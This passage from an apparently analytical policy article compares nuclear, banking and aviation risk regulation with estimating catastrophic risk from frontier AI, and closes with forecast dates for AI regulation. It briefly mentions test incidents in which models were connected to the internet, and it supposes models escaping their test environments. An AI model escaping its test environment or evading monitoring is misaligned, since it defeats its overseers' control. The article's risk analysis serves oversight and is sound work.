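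All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a setup mistake connected the models to the internet. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Four incidents with one cause are much weaker evidence about the next model than four with independent causes, and correcting the setup may immediately change the incident rate.

Companies could still copy the NRC's program on near misses. If models escaped their test environments 20 times a year and each escape had a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a disaster, the yearly risk would be about one in 100. Analysts could count the escapes but would have to estimate the chance that one leads to disaster. OpenAI's guidelines require tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use, so the company will have the data for such a count.

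### What to do with bad numbers

Reactor regulation offers the best argument for publishing imperfect estimates now. Outsiders could find the control-rod mistake in WASH-1400 because the team had written down its calculation, and later studies improved on the method. Verbal estimates give reviewers less to correct. METR and Anthropic agreed that a risk was "very low", but neither could tell from the phrase whether the other meant one in 1,000 or one in a million. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports the same approach for regulation generally, urging governments to agree on safeguards today and strengthen them with experience.

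A regulator could also design limits that allow for inaccurate estimates. In the British nuclear rules that Ziosi and colleagues cite, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If an estimate of one in 100,000 were wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the operator's duty would be the same. A company that publishes an estimate early may use it to reassure people, as the NRC did, and then have to defend it.

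Supporters of safety cases and fixed margins can reply that a good rule works even when nobody knows the odds. A ceiling on UBS's mortgage holdings would have worked this way, as does the rule that no single failure may destroy an airliner. An AI company can keep a model under test off the internet, and an auditor can confirm that it is offline without estimating the risk. But without some idea of the risk, the company can't tell whether using a fifth more computing power for monitoring is too much or far too little, and the staff who want to cut the extra computing will have a figure for the savings.

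The case for keeping risk estimates advisory rests mainly on banking, where JPMorgan's traders fought over a risk measure that limited them. If an estimate informs a decision but cannot block it alone, staff gain less by distorting it and may report bad news sooner. The NRC treats risk results this way and has used them for decades. But managers can ignore an advisory estimate without consequence, and American intelligence analysts mostly ignored their accurate prediction market. Unwelcome estimates would be harder to ignore if decision makers had to reply to them in writing, as OpenAI's training teams must reply to a dissenting report.

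The NRC combines all three approaches. An AI regulator could start the same way, but it would have to do without the pump records.

### Dates to watch

- **January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect. If the state or an outside group starts estimating how close each reported incident came to a disaster, AI will have the beginnings of a near-miss program.
- **Mid-February 2027:** Anthropic's third Risk Report is due by then on its own schedule. A stated probability for any of its main threats would be a surprise, and a probability that could stop a release would be a much bigger one.
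- **2028:** Illinois requires the first annual audits of large frontier developers. The chance that any of the first audits checks a company against a maximum probability of harm is perhaps 10 percent. It is more likely, perhaps 40 percent, that an auditor will criticize a company for giving too little evidence for a rating in words, as METR did in 2026.
- **2029:** The second round of audits will be the first chance to see whether estimates for an unchanged model moved after a change of method, and in which direction.
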